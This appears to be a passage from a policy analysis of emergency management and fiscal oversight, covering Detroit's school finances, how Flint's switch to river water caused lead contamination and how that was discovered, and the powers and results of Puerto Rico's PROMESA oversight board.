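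Michigan funds schools by the pupil, so when enrolment drops, a district's income falls faster than its costs. Suppose 1,000 pupils leave a district with 100 schools, and each takes $7,500 of funding. The district loses $7.5 million, but each school loses only ten children on average, spread over several grades. It still needs almost all its teachers and must heat the same building. The pupils who stayed also cost more to teach, because nearly one in five had special educational needs, and the district had to cover much of the extra cost from its general budget.

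The rival explanation accounts for most of the decline, because enrolment fell at a similar pace before and after 2009. An elected board would probably have run large deficits too. However, this also weakens the case for appointing a manager, who could cancel contracts and close schools but not change the state's funding rules. The managers also caused some of the damage, including the transfer of fifteen schools and the unpaid pension contributions.

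### Why the city's bankruptcy would not have worked for the schools

Bankruptcy would have done little for the school district. The state backed nearly all of its $1.9 billion in operating debts, and property taxes secured its other debts. If a judge had cancelled operating debt, the state or other school districts would have had to pay most of it. In the city's bankruptcy, the losses had fallen largely on retirees and on private investors and insurers, who had lawyers in court and money to contribute to a settlement. The school managers had nobody comparable to bargain with, and their main creditor was in effect the government that had appointed them.

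Orr also had a much narrower job. He had to produce a plan that a judge would approve, and he had a good reason to finish within about 18 months. A school manager had to balance the budget, keep families from leaving, repair old buildings and improve teaching, with no court-imposed deadline. State and private money arrived while Orr was still in office, but the money for the schools took seven years to arrive.

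### The 2016 rescue

In June 2016 the legislature split the district in two. The old district kept the debts and a property tax to repay them, while a new one, the Detroit Public Schools Community District, took over the schools, and the state replaced the lost tax revenue. The Citizens Research Council had estimated that a plan like this would divert about $71 million a year. In 2015 it also calculated that other districts could lose about $50 per pupil, according to Michigan Public's *Other schools would pay the price if DPS's debt is forgiven* (2015). Detroit's voters elected a new school board in November 2016, and it took office in January 2017 under the same state commission that oversaw the city.

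### Finances up to 2026

The commission ended active oversight of the city in April 2018, after three balanced budgets, and has waived it every year since. In April 2026 the council adopted its thirteenth balanced budget in a row. If the waivers continue, the commission's role should end in June 2028, according to the minutes of the Detroit Financial Review Commission's *City of Detroit Regular Meeting* (2026). The bankruptcy court closed the case in May 2026. Moody's now rates the city A3, and S&P rates it BBB+.

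These budgets were easier to balance because the bankruptcy plan let the city pause its contributions to the old pension funds for ten years, and the federal government gave Detroit more than $800 million in pandemic aid. The city resumed the pension payments in the 2024 budget year and has made them while keeping reserves of more than $500 million. Raiyn (2026) reported in *Detroit Evening Report* that officials in September 2026 expected revenue to rise again.

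The city has also used $10 million a year from surpluses to give affected retirees an extra payment, which is small compared with what they lost. KUNC's *How Detroit is recovering from bankruptcy* (2026) called the recovery remarkable but uneven, with some neighbourhoods seeing little benefit.

The new school district has run surpluses since the rescue. In June 2026 its elected board adopted a balanced budget that assumes enrolment will grow by 3 percent, or 1,540 pupils, bringing in about $15.8 million. The rescue removed the old debts at almost the same time as voters got their board back, so we cannot tell from the surpluses which change mattered more. Pupils' results are still poor. Singer and Lenhoff (2026) argue in *Detroit students need more support outside of school* that the schools deserve more credit than they get, and that other public bodies need to improve children's lives outside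 the classroom.

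## Flint: how the water decisions were made and how the error was found

In April 2014 Flint's emergency manager, Darnell Earley, who later ran Detroit's schools, switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River. The city's treatment plant did not add the chemical that keeps pipes from corroding. Lead then got into the tap water of a city of about 99,000 people. Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015.

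Flint was already in trouble when Governor Snyder appointed an emergency manager in late 2011. General Motors had closed most of its factories there, and the state had run the city's finances once before, from 2002 to 2004. Elected governments had put too little money into the water pipes, and a shrinking number of customers had to pay for a system built for a larger city. Four men served as emergency manager before the state ended the emergency in April 2015.

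### The pipeline and the river

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit for about fifty years. The city's *CoF Water System QA* says Flint paid $12.4 million in its last year with Detroit and expected the bill to reach about $16 million in 2015. In July 2011, while elected officials still ran Flint, an engineering firm compared the city's water supply options for the council. It found that staying with Detroit would cost the most in the long run, and that using the Flint River permanently would require more than $60 million of work up front. The firm favoured joining the Karegnondi Water Authority, a group of local governments that planned a new pipeline from Lake Huron.

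In December 2012 city and state treasury officials agreed to stop considering the river. On 25 March 2013 the council voted 7–1 to join the pipeline and buy 16 million gallons a day. The vote was advisory because the council had no power to commit the city. Within days Ed Kurtz, then the emergency manager, authorised a purchase of up to 18 million gallons a day. He justified it in the City of Flint's *Resolution to Purchase Capacity from Karegnondi Water Authority* (2013) on the grounds that the region would pay $2.1 billion over 25 years to stay with Detroit, or $1.9 billion to build the pipeline. The extra two million gallons could cost Flint about $710,000 a year. According to Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, the city used at most 14 million gallons a day in its busiest months.

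The state treasurer approved the pipeline purchase in April 2013, and Detroit gave a year's notice that it would end Flint's long-term contract. The pipeline would not open before 2016. Detroit was willing to keep selling water on a short-term contract, but that would have cost at least $10 million more over the two years.

Reporters have found no document that identifies who revived the idea of using the river. In June 2013 Kurtz hired the engineering firm Lockwood, Andrews & Newnam to prepare the city's backup treatment plant to run on river water for about two years. The engineers, city staff and state regulators met that week and agreed that the river would be harder to treat but usable. In March 2014 Earley, by then the manager, wrote to Detroit to decline the short-term contract.

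Under the plan, the city could use money it no longer sent to Detroit to pay for about $9 million of upgrades that the plant needed before it could treat the pipeline's raw lake water. Flint had tested the plant on river water every few months for decades, but those tests were too short to show what months of river water would do to the pipes.

Four weeks before the switch, the Associated Press (2014) reported that Flint had still not sent the state the right paperwork, and that approval could take 30 to 45 days once it did. The city's public works director said Flint could keep buying Detroit's water if it had to. The state issued the permits in April anyway. Flint's water administrator warned that the plant was not ready, according to *Getting Serious about Useful Chemistry Learning*, but officials went ahead. On 25 April they toasted one another with glasses of water and made the switch.

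### Why lead got into the water

Lead pipes connected thousands of Flint homes to the water mains, and many houses also had lead solder or brass fittings. Detroit treated its water with orthophosphate, which reacts with the lead on the inside of a pipe to form a mineral crust. The crust hardly dissolves, so it keeps the water away from the metal. It lasts only while the water supplies phosphate and the water's chemistry stays fairly stable.

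The river water contained much more chloride than Detroit's water, and chloride speeds up the corrosion of lead and iron. The Flint plant added no phosphate. Over the following months the crust dissolved and broke away, and lead entered the water as dissolved metal and as loose particles. Because of the particles, one glass could hold a large dose of lead while the next from the same tap held very little.

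The iron mains also rusted, which turned the water brown. Rust uses up chlorine, which utilities add to kill bacteria. When bacteria appeared, Flint added more chlorine. Chlorine reacts with plant matter in river water to form trihalomethanes, which can raise the risk of cancer over years of exposure.

The federal Lead and Copper Rule required a water system of Flint's size to control corrosion. Staff at the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, which enforced federal drinking-water law in the state, misread the rule and told Flint to run two six-month rounds of tests before deciding on treatment. Marc Edwards, a corrosion engineer at Virginia Tech, later estimated that phosphate treatment to control corrosion would have cost about $100 a day.

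### Eighteen months on river water

Within weeks, residents complained that the water was smelly and discoloured, and some reported rashes and hair loss. In the summer of 2014 the city found bacteria in the water and told some neighbourhoods to boil it. That October General Motors stopped using city water at its engine plant because it was corroding equipment, and switched to a nearby township's supply (Michigan Public, 2015). Water that corrodes engine parts also corrodes pipes, so this was the clearest early warning that Flint's managers received. The same month, members of the governor's staff suggested returning to Detroit's water. Others rejected this because of the cost and because the environment department kept assuring them that Flint's water was safe.

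An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease had begun in June 2014. People catch this severe pneumonia by breathing in droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria, which grow more easily when chlorine is low. About 90 people in the county fell ill in 2014 and 2015, and at least 12 died. State and county health officials suspected a link to the water during the outbreak but did not warn the public until January 2016. The cause remains partly disputed because many patients had stayed at one hospital, but researchers who compared chlorine levels across the city later linked most of the cases to the river water.

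In January 2015 the city told residents that trihalomethanes had exceeded the federal limit. That month Detroit offered to reconnect Flint and waive a $4 million fee. Gerald Ambrose, who had just replaced Earley, told the council that reconnecting was not in the plan.

Ambrose (2015), in *EM Letter to Treasury Regarding Water*, gave the state his full reasons. He estimated that Detroit's water would cost $22 million a year, and that Flint would save $3 million in running costs and could free up another $9 million by cancelling nearly all improvements to the system. He put the remaining gap at $12 million or more, although his figures imply about $10 million, and said that rates would have to rise by at least 30 percent. The average household already paid $149 a month for water and sewer service, and the water fund had only $740,745 to spare. He also argued that Detroit's water might not fix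 the smell and colour, which he blamed on old pipes.

Any elected mayor would have faced these constraints too. But Ambrose's argument depended on the water being safe, and for that he relied on test results reported to the environment department.

On 23 March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to do "all things necessary" to return to Detroit's water. The dissenter, council president Josh Freeman, told Michigan Public (2015) that the phrase might commit the city to raising rates by 30 or 40 percent. Mayor Dayne Walling also opposed going back. In a statement published by the City of Flint, Ambrose called the vote "incomprehensible" and said that Detroit's water was no safer than Flint's.

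At the end of April the state lent Flint money to clear its remaining deficit, on the condition that the city not return to Detroit's water without state approval. The governor then declared the emergency over and replaced the manager with a transition board, but elected officials still could not reverse the manager's decision.

### How officials missed the lead and outsiders found it

Officials in Flint failed at all five steps of correcting the mistake, from noticing it to repairing the harm.

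The city's tap-water tests should have revealed the lead. Under federal rules, a city exceeds the lead "action level" if more than 10 percent of its samples are above 15 parts per billion (ppb). Samples are supposed to come from the homes at greatest risk, but Flint's staff did not identify which homes had lead pipes. They also told residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before taking a sample, which flushes lead out. In the second round of tests, in the first half of 2015, eight of 71 samples (11 percent) were above 15 ppb. State officials had the city drop two of them as invalid, which left six of 69 (9 percent), so Flint passed.

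One of the two rejected samples came from the home of LeeAnne Walters and contained 104 ppb of lead. A later test of her water found 397 ppb. She contacted Miguel Del Toral, a drinking-water specialist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who asked the state what Flint was doing about corrosion. The environment department told him in February 2015 that the city had a corrosion-control programme, but admitted in April that the city had none.

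Del Toral reported the problem in an internal memo in June 2015, but his superiors did not act on it quickly. Walters gave a copy to Curt Guyette, a reporter working for the American Civil Liberties Union, who published it in July. After the memo became public, the EPA's regional head apologised to Flint's mayor. A spokesman for the environment department told residents worried about lead that they could relax.

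Residents then helped Edwards's team at Virginia Tech by handing out sampling kits across the city that August. A tenth of the results from the 269 homes sampled were above 27 ppb, almost twice the action level. The state questioned these findings too. An employee of its health department had noticed an unusual rise in children's blood lead in the summer of 2014, but the department attributed it to the season. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's main public hospital, had to compile children's blood lead figures from her hospital's records. She announced them at a press conference on 24 September 2015, and the state disputed them for about a week before its own analysis matched hers.

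Many people noticed the problem and reported it long before anyone with the power to act accepted their reports. Residents persuaded their council, but the manager answered only to the governor, whose office relied on a few staff in the departments that had made the mistake. Reporters and scientists succeeded because they took the evidence to the public, which made it hard for the state to ignore.

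Once the state accepted the evidence, it reversed the decision in about two weeks. Snyder announced the return to Detroit's water on 8 October, the transition board approved it on 12 October, and the water arrived on 16 October. Reconnecting cost $12 million, about the amount Ambrose had called unaffordable. According to CBS News (2015), Snyder asked legislators for half, a foundation promised $4 million, and the council unanimously approved the other $2 million. Repairing the harm took much longer because the damaged pipes went on releasing lead for months.

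### What the blood tests found

*Elevated blood lead levels in children* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016) compared blood tests from 2013 and 2015 on about 1,500 children under five. It defined an elevated level as at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the threshold federal health officials then used to identify children with unusually high exposure. The share of children with elevated levels rose from 2.4 to 4.9 percent in Flint, and by 6.6 percentage points in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water. It did not change significantly outside the city.

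Government scientists checked the result on a larger sample of 9,422 tests from 7,306 children in the area that the city's water served (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016, *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*).

| Period | Tests | Share at or above 5 µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit water, April 2013 to April 2014 | 2,408 | 3.1% |
| River water, April 2014 to 2 January 2015 | 1,694 | 5.0% |
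| River water after the trihalomethane notice, to October 2015 | 1,990 | 3.9% |
| Detroit water again, to March 2016 | 3,330 | 1.4% |

The first months on river water include summer and autumn but little of winter, and children's blood lead is usually highest in summer, when they play outdoors in contaminated soil and dust. After adjusting for season and age, Kennedy and colleagues found that the odds of a high result were 46 percent higher in those months than before the switch. At the earlier rate, roughly 25 to 30 of the 84 high results in that period would not have occurred. More children than that were affected, because many were never tested. The drop after the January notice may have come from families switching to bottled water. The notice was not about lead, but it persuaded people to stop drinking tap water.

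Other researchers asked how unusual these levels were. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan* found summer peaks every year before the switch, which suggests that soil was an important source of lead. But comparing summers removes most of the seasonal effect, and the share of high results went from 3.6 percent in the summer of 2013 to about 7 percent in 2014 and 6 percent in 2015. Winkler, in *What was the effect of the water supply change in Flint, MI*, summarises a study of 5,663 tests in which blood lead averaged 1.32 micrograms during the river-water period, down from 1.47 in an earlier period. Blood lead had been falling across the country for years, so an 18-month average could fall even while the water was adding lead.

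The strongest challenge has come partly from Edwards, who had helped to expose the crisis. In *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment*, Roy, Petrie and colleagues (2023) compared Flint with Detroit and with the whole state from 2011 to 2019. In 2014, the worst year of the crisis, 3.72 percent of tested Flint children had high blood lead, down from 5.42 percent in 2011. The 2014 rate was 3.52 percent across Michigan, and Detroit's was more than twice Flint's. Special education enrolment nevertheless rose sharply in Flint after 2015. Roy and colleagues suggest that constant predictions of brain damage may have led parents and teachers to expect problems and find them. They call this a nocebo effect.

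That comparison is good evidence against the claim that the water poisoned a whole generation, but it does not show that the water was harmless. Detroit's children had more lead in their blood than Flint's for reasons that predate the switch, so the comparison does not measure how much the switch raised levels in Flint. Blood tests also miss some of the exposure, because lead leaves the blood within weeks and most children are tested at age one or two, after the months when a bottle-fed baby drinks the most tap water for its size. Of the 1,694 tests from the first months on river water, only 145 were on babies under one. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)*, proposed measuring the lead stored in children's baby teeth instead, which would record exposure in infancy.

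*The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes*, published in 2024, found that pupils' maths scores fell after the crisis and that more of them needed special education. But pupils in homes with lead pipes did about as badly as those in homes with copper pipes, which fear, stress and disruption could explain better than lead. Together, the studies support a real rise in lead exposure that was modest on average, larger in some neighbourhoods and concentrated in the summers. The deaths from Legionnaires' disease were probably the gravest harm of the switch, though they get less attention than the lead.

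### The task force's verdict

In October 2015 Snyder appointed a five-member task force that included a former Republican leader of the state senate, a former Democratic legislator and a Flint paediatrician. Its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) is based on public records and more than 60 interviews. The task force could not compel anyone to testify, and Lockwood, Andrews & Newnam, the engineers Kurtz had hired, never answered its questions.

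The task force gave the environment department primary responsibility because it had misread the Lead and Copper Rule and tried to discredit the people who raised the alarm. It also found that the managers, not local elected officials, had chosen the river and delayed the return to Detroit's water. The health department had failed to analyse its own data, the EPA had deferred to the state for too long, and Flint's water staff were not prepared to run the plant full time. The governor's office had relied on a few officials in one or two departments. Snyder's defenders often said that government had failed at every level. The task force replied that this might be technically true but that the causes lay mainly with the state, through its agencies and appointed managers.

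Davis and colleagues found that emergency managers often lacked the expertise to run anything except finances, and that residents had almost no way to challenge their decisions. Ken Sikkema, the former Republican leader, told Michigan Public (2016) that the emergency manager law did a "tremendous job" on finances but was "loosey-goosey on everything else". The task force recommended that the state consider an official to represent local concerns, a body to hear appeals against managers' decisions, or a formal role for elected officials in the most important decisions. Any of these would have given the council a way to pursue what it voted for in March 2015. The legislature did not adopt them.

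The task force also called the crisis a case of environmental injustice, since most of Flint's residents are Black and about 40 percent are poor. Michigan's Civil Rights Commission went further in 2017, concluding that the crisis did not start with the takeover and that racism in housing and other policies had shaped Flint long before any manager arrived (reported by Michigan Public, 2017).

### Did the manager law cause the crisis?

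The governor's office told reporters in 2015 that Flint's council and mayor had decided to use the river. Reporter Lindsey Smith checked this claim in Michigan Public's *Some state officials still in denial or misinformed over Flint River decision* (2015) and found that the council had voted only for the pipeline, though one councilman openly supported using the river. The confusion persists in a chronology published by the television station KTVZ, which has the state treasurer approving the river on the council's recommendation. By choosing the pipeline, the council shares some responsibility for the two-year gap that the managers had to fill, but it did not choose the river over a short-term contract with Detroit.

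A better defence of the law is that the regulator failed, not the manager system. An elected council would have had the same regulator, which would probably have misread the rule in the same way. Smith similarly argued that if the environment department had required proper treatment, it would hardly have mattered who chose the river. Elected governments have mishandled lead too. In Newark, New Jersey, tests began to exceed the action level in 2017, and the elected mayor's administration played down the problem for more than a year before it handed out filters.

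The law's effect on how long the error lasted is much clearer. In March 2015 the council voted 7-1 to stop using river water, a margin large enough to override a mayor's veto. Under a normal city government, that vote would probably have ended the use of the river almost seven months earlier than it did. The worst of the lead exposure had passed by the time of the vote, since the share of children with high blood lead peaked in the summer of 2014. But an earlier return would have spared residents a second summer on river water, when about half of the Legionnaires' cases occurred.

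The council might have hesitated if it had had to find the money itself. Its members knew that Ambrose could block them, so their vote did not commit them to any spending, and Freeman's question about rates had no good answer. Still, governments usually find emergency money once they accept that there is an emergency. In a city run by elected officials, public debate would also have forced somebody to defend the water to people who could vote them out. At their first chance, in November 2015, Flint's voters replaced Walling, who had backed the switch to the river and drunk the tap water on television, with Karen Weaver.

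The takeover also put the governor in charge of both the water system and its regulator, whereas the state normally regulates a city run by local officials. There is no good evidence that the environment department was more lenient with Flint because the state was running it, but the takeover removed a local government with an independent reason to question the department's advice. The manager law therefore probably did not cause the missing treatment, but it did make the mistake harder to reverse.

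### Prosecutions

Michigan's attorney general, Bill Schuette, charged 15 people between 2016 and 2017. He accused Earley and Ambrose of obtaining bond money for the pipeline by passing the project off as an environmental clean-up. Seven defendants, mostly state employees, pleaded no contest to minor offences. In 2019 prosecutors under Schuette's successor, Dana Nessel, dropped the charges against the other eight and restarted the investigation, saying the first one had not collected all the evidence.

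In January 2021 new indictments named nine people, again including Earley and Ambrose. Snyder faced two misdemeanour charges of neglecting his duty. The former state health director and the former chief medical executive faced charges of involuntary manslaughter over nine deaths from Legionnaires' disease. A single judge had issued the indictments after hearing evidence in secret, under an old and rarely used Michigan procedure. In June 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that the law did not allow a single judge to issue indictments, and lower courts then threw out the cases. Nessel's office ended the prosecutions in October 2023. Nobody went to prison, and no jury decided whether any official had committed a crime.

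### Settlements, new pipes and the end of the federal order

The civil cases produced much more. The state agreed in 2020 to pay $600 million to residents, and the city's insurers added $20 million. The elected council approved the city's share that December despite members' doubts about how the money would reach people, according to Michigan Public's *Flint city council approves using insurance money for water crisis settlement* (2020). A federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million in November 2021 and reserved roughly 80 percent for people who were under 18 when the exposure began. In April 2024, ten years after the switch, residents had still received none of it. Engineering firms that had advised the city settled separately. Veolia, which had reviewed Flint's water quality for Ambrose in early 2015, paid the most, with one settlement of $25 million and another of $53 million.

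Using the river was supposed to save about $10 million over two years. Roy and colleagues put total public relief and settlement money at more than $1.2 billion.

Flint never used the new pipeline as its main supply. In 2017 the council voted 5–4 to approve a 30-year contract with the regional authority that had taken over Detroit's suburban water system. CBS News reported that a court had ordered the negotiations and that the deal relieved Flint of its debts to the pipeline authority.

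A group of local pastors, a resident and two national organisations sued over the water in 2016, and their 2017 settlement required the city to replace its lead pipes. Flint missed the January 2020 deadline for finishing the work and several later ones, and a federal judge held the city in contempt in March 2024. The delays happened after elected officials had regained control of the city. *EPA ends emergency order for Flint's water* (Willson, 2025) reports that Flint had replaced more than 97 percent of the lead pipes by May 2025. The city told the court that summer that it had completed the work.

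The EPA issued an emergency order in January 2016, three months after Flint returned to Detroit's water, and lifted it on 19 May 2025. EPA (2025) wrote to the state and the city that Flint had stayed below the lead action level since July 2016 and had built a backup supply, and that treatment with orthophosphate was working. Many residents still drink only bottled water.

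## Puerto Rico's oversight board: powers, results and objections

Flint's residents could at least vote against the governor who sent their managers. Puerto Rico's 3.2 million residents are US citizens, but they cannot vote for president, and their one delegate in the House of Representatives has no vote on final passage of bills. Since 2016 the president and congressional leaders have chosen the members of the oversight board, which has the final say over the island's budget. The board has cut far more debt than Kevyn Orr did in Detroit, and it is still in charge after ten years.

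### Why Puerto Rico could not file for bankruptcy

Puerto Rico's elected governments ran up its debt. The island had a deficit every year from 2002 to the 2015 crisis, according to *Puerto Rico* (Sager, 2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Officials overestimated revenue, spent more than the legislature had approved, borrowed to balance budgets and put too little into pensions. The economy had also been shrinking since 2005, as people left and energy and imports stayed expensive. By 2016 the island owed $72 billion on its bonds, more than its annual output, and its pension funds were $55 billion short, according to *PROMESA* (Center for New Economy, 2021).

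Governor Alejandro García Padilla announced in June 2015 that the debt was not payable, and defaults began in August. Puerto Rico could not use Chapter 9 bankruptcy as Detroit had. Congress had excluded the island's cities and public agencies from Chapter 9 in 1984 without explaining why. The central government would have been ineligible anyway, as state governments are.

Puerto Rico then wrote its own bankruptcy law for its public corporations, and bondholders sued. In June 2016 the US Supreme Court struck the law down. It held that Puerto Rico counted as a state under the rule that stops states from writing their own municipal bankruptcy laws, but not under the rule that lets a state's cities file for bankruptcy. Puerto Rico also could not turn to the IMF, as Greece had. Velázquez, a member of the creditors' committee in the later bankruptcy, told Law360 (2026) that "decolonization" would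 have been the better remedy, since either a state or a country would have had some way to restructure its debt.

President Obama signed PROMESA on 30 June 2016. The next day Puerto Rico missed a $779 million payment on its general obligation bonds, which have first claim on its taxes under its constitution. The law immediately paused creditors' lawsuits. A former Treasury official told Law360 that this stopped a "race to the courthouse", in which whoever sued first might have been paid out of money for schools and hospitals.

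### Who sits on the board and who pays

Congress modeled Puerto Rico's oversight board on Washington, D.C.'s control board of the 1990s. Under the amended *Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act* (2023), the president appoints all seven members. The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate supply lists of candidates for six seats, and the president chooses anyone he wants for the seventh. If he picks someone who isn't on a list for one of the six seats, the Senate must confirm the choice. In 2016 Republicans led both chambers, so their lists filled four seats. One member must live or have their main business in Puerto Rico, and nobody who has held elected office there can serve. The governor attends but cannot vote.

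Members serve three-year terms without pay, and the president can remove them only for cause. That limit became relevant when President Trump tried to dismiss most of them in 2025. Delgado (2026) reports in *The Financial Oversight and Management Board may have gained stability* that a court has permanently blocked three of the removals.

Congress made the board part of Puerto Rico's government, not the federal one, so Puerto Rico pays for it. The board alone decides how much it needs, and the money must come from a source the legislature cannot control. Neither the governor nor the legislature may supervise the board or review its work.

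### Fiscal plans, budgets and blocked laws

Each year's budget has to fit a fiscal plan that covers at least five years. The governor drafts the plan, which must meet fourteen requirements. Among other things, it must fund essential services and pensions adequately, end structural deficits, make the debt sustainable and respect creditors' legal priorities. These goals conflict when money is short, and the act neither ranks them nor defines essential services. If the board rejects the draft, the governor can revise it until the board's deadline. If the governor has not submitted an acceptable plan by then, the board writes its own, which the law treats as approved by the governor.

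The board reviews each budget twice. It gives the governor a revenue forecast, checks the governor's draft, and sends it to the legislature, then checks the version the legislature adopts. If the elected branches have not agreed on a budget that complies by the day before the fiscal year starts, the board's own budget takes effect. The forecast also gives the board power. If the board expects $12 billion in revenue and legislators expect $12.5 billion, they cannot spend the difference, however good their reasons.

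The governor reports actual revenue and spending every quarter. If the government overspends and doesn't correct it, the board must cut spending other than debt payments.

The board can also block laws. The governor must send it each new law within seven business days, with an estimate of the cost and a statement of whether the law fits the plan. If the law does not fit, the board can order the government to correct it or explain the difference, and can then block its enforcement. In 2024 the board objected to a law that set a new base salary for school cafeteria workers, because legislators had not found savings or revenue to pay for it. Over ten years it has challenged 10 laws in court and objected to more than 60 measures still before the legislature, according to *A fourth branch of government?* (Díaz, 2026).

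Some of those laws had little to do with government spending. One, passed in 2022, restored some vacation and sick leave for private-sector workers. The board argued that it would slow growth and reduce tax revenue. By that reasoning, almost any economic policy could conflict with a fiscal plan. A federal judge voided the law in 2023, partly because the government had not supplied a proper cost estimate.

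The board can recommend laws but cannot pass them, and the elected branches can refuse a recommendation if they explain why. In 2018 the board wanted a law that compensates workers fired without just cause repealed. The island's Senate refused, so the board imposed a budget without the Christmas bonuses for public employees that it had offered in exchange for the repeal.

The act bars federal district courts from reviewing the board's certification of a plan or budget. Residents can report errors in a fiscal plan, but only the board can correct them.

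Defenders of the board can argue that the legislature still gives too little weight to what bills cost. It set up its own budget office in 2023 to estimate those costs. Sager reports that in fiscal year 2024 legislators enacted 180 laws without an estimate and 11 with one, and that officials said legislators often passed bills despite the office's warnings. The board may be part of the reason, because a legislator can vote for a popular bill knowing that the board will block it and take the blame.

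### The Supreme Court on appointments and documents

Aurelius, a hedge fund that held Puerto Rican bonds, and a union of electricity workers argued that the board's members were federal officers whom the Senate should have confirmed. An appeals court agreed in 2019, which put the bankruptcy in doubt. In June 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Breyer wrote that the Constitution's rules on appointments apply in Puerto Rico, but only to officers of the United States. He concluded that the board's members were not such officers because their duties, which include certifying the island's budget and representing its government in bankruptcy court, were mainly local.

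Justice Sotomayor agreed only reluctantly, questioning whether Congress could impose such a board after approving Puerto Rico's own constitution in 1952. The court did not answer that question because the parties had not properly raised it. In her view, the board's members worked in a "twilight zone of accountability" because Puerto Ricans had not chosen them and the federal rules on appointments did not apply to them.

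In May 2023 the court ruled 8–1 for the board in a dispute over access to its documents. Puerto Rico's constitution gives people a right to see public records, and the Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, a group of investigative journalists in San Juan, had sued in 2017 for the board's communications with officials. The board released thousands of documents but withheld others. Justice Kagan wrote that governments are immune from such suits unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and that Congress had not done so in PROMESA. The court assumed, without deciding, that Puerto Rico has this immunity and that the board shares it.

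Because both rulings treated the board as a local body, federal rules on appointments do not bind it, and journalists could not use federal courts to enforce the island's own rules on openness. The board publishes its plans and budgets and explains many of its decisions, which gives it some throughput legitimacy. But it can also meet in private, and outsiders cannot easily check what it leaves out.

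### The 2022 restructuring

The board filed for bankruptcy on the government's behalf in May 2017, under a part of PROMESA that resembles Chapter 9. Only the board could propose a plan, and Laura Taylor Swain, a federal judge from New York, had to approve it. The first restructuring, in 2019, covered bonds backed by sales tax and cut that debt by 32 percent. In March 2022 the central government replaced $34.3 billion of obligations with $7.4 billion of new bonds.

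That is a 78 percent cut in the government's debt, but creditors lost less because they also received about $7 billion in cash and securities that pay out when tax collections beat the plan's forecast. The campaign group Center for Popular Democracy's *PROMESA Has Failed* (2021) objected that hedge funds which had bought bonds cheaply would sometimes recover nearly all they had paid, while the board wanted to cut payments to small local businesses and people with civil rights judgments by 80 percent. Detroit's bankruptcy had favoured pensioners over bondholders, but in Puerto Rico most bondholders did much better than ordinary suppliers.

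Estimates of the total debt reduction differ widely. *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* (Morales, 2026) gives the board's figure, and *Ten years after a federal takeover, Puerto Rico takes stock* (2026), from the Miami public radio station WLRN, gives a larger one.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The board's total, as Morales reports it | over $70 billion | $37 billion |
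| WLRN | $73 billion | $31 billion |
| Completed restructurings, including claims other than bonds (Sager) | $63 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Audited public debt, 2016 and 2022 (Sager) | about $66 billion | about $53 billion |

The board's total probably includes the electric utility, which owes roughly $9 billion and has not yet restructured. Adding its debt to the completed restructurings gives totals of $72 billion before and $37 billion after. The audited figures fall by only 19 percent, partly because they end in June 2022, before the highway authority cut its debt by more than 80 percent that December.

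The Financial Oversight and Management Board claims much more than this. Its *Annual Reports* page says that its work saved Puerto Rico more than $76 billion, or $38 for every dollar the board spent. The total includes principal and interest that Puerto Rico no longer owes, and nearly $30 billion of spending in bills that the board blocked. But the island was never going to pay the old debt in full, and some of the blocked spending would have benefited the people who received it, so the $38 figure is a poor measure of what the board itself achieved.

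Puerto Rico needed a bankruptcy court and someone to file the case, but it is less clear that the island needed a board with power over cafeteria salaries. Critics who want the debt relief without the board's power to override elected officials would need a different law. Congress chose to tie the two together in the act, so that if a court struck down the board, the bankruptcy process would fall with it.

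### How the legislature stopped the pension cuts

The legislature had one real veto. Only a Puerto Rican law could authorise the new bonds, and under PROMESA, Judge Swain could not confirm a debt plan until the government had every approval that local law required.

The board's plan would have cut pensions above $1,500 a month by up to 8.5 percent, so a retired clerk with $2,000 a month would have lost as much as $170. Pedro Pierluisi, then governor, supported the debt deal but opposed the cuts, as did the leaders of both main parties. In October 2021 the legislature passed a law that authorised the bonds only if the plan did not cut monthly pensions. The board objected at first, but then dropped the cuts and agreed to give the public university $500 million a year for five years. Swain confirmed the plan in January 2022.

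The board still froze teachers' and judges' pensions, so their future work would earn no further benefits under the old system. They gained access to Social Security for the first time, according to Bond Case Briefs (2022). Thousands of teachers walked out that February over their pay and pensions.

Greek members of parliament also had a vote, but rejecting a memorandum would have left the treasury without cash within weeks. Puerto Rico's legislators could refuse without that immediate risk because the court was holding off the creditors and the government had money in the bank. The board had spent more than four years on its plan and could not finish it without their votes.

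### Growth, Hurricane Maria and federal money

The board's first fiscal plan, certified in March 2017, combined deep cuts with a forecast that growth would return within ten years. The economists Martin Guzman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that, as in Greece, the forecast underestimated how much the cuts would shrink the economy. Nobody can test that claim, because Hurricane Maria hit the island in September 2017. The storm killed thousands of people, destroyed the power grid and drove many residents to the mainland.

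The board's April 2018 plan expected output to fall by more than 10 percent in the year of Hurricane Maria and then to rebound strongly as reconstruction money arrived. Official figures later showed a fall of less than 5 percent, and the rebound was weak because federal agencies released the money slowly. The board was therefore too pessimistic about the year of the storm and too optimistic about the recovery, whereas the troika repeatedly overestimated growth. From 2021, tax collections ran well ahead of the board's forecasts, helped by federal pandemic aid.

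Sager reports that inflation-adjusted gross national product, which leaves out foreign companies' production on the island, fell by about 2 percent a year from 2016 to 2019 and grew by 0.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2024. Neither figure measures the board's effect, because the earlier period includes Hurricane Maria and the economy had been shrinking for a decade before the board arrived. Puerto Rican officials partly credit the later growth to federal hurricane and pandemic money, and they worry about what will happen when it runs out. The legislature's budget office has estimated that if the population had held steady, the economy would have grown slightly between 2008 and 2022 instead of shrinking by 15.8 percent. Much of the population loss came before the board.

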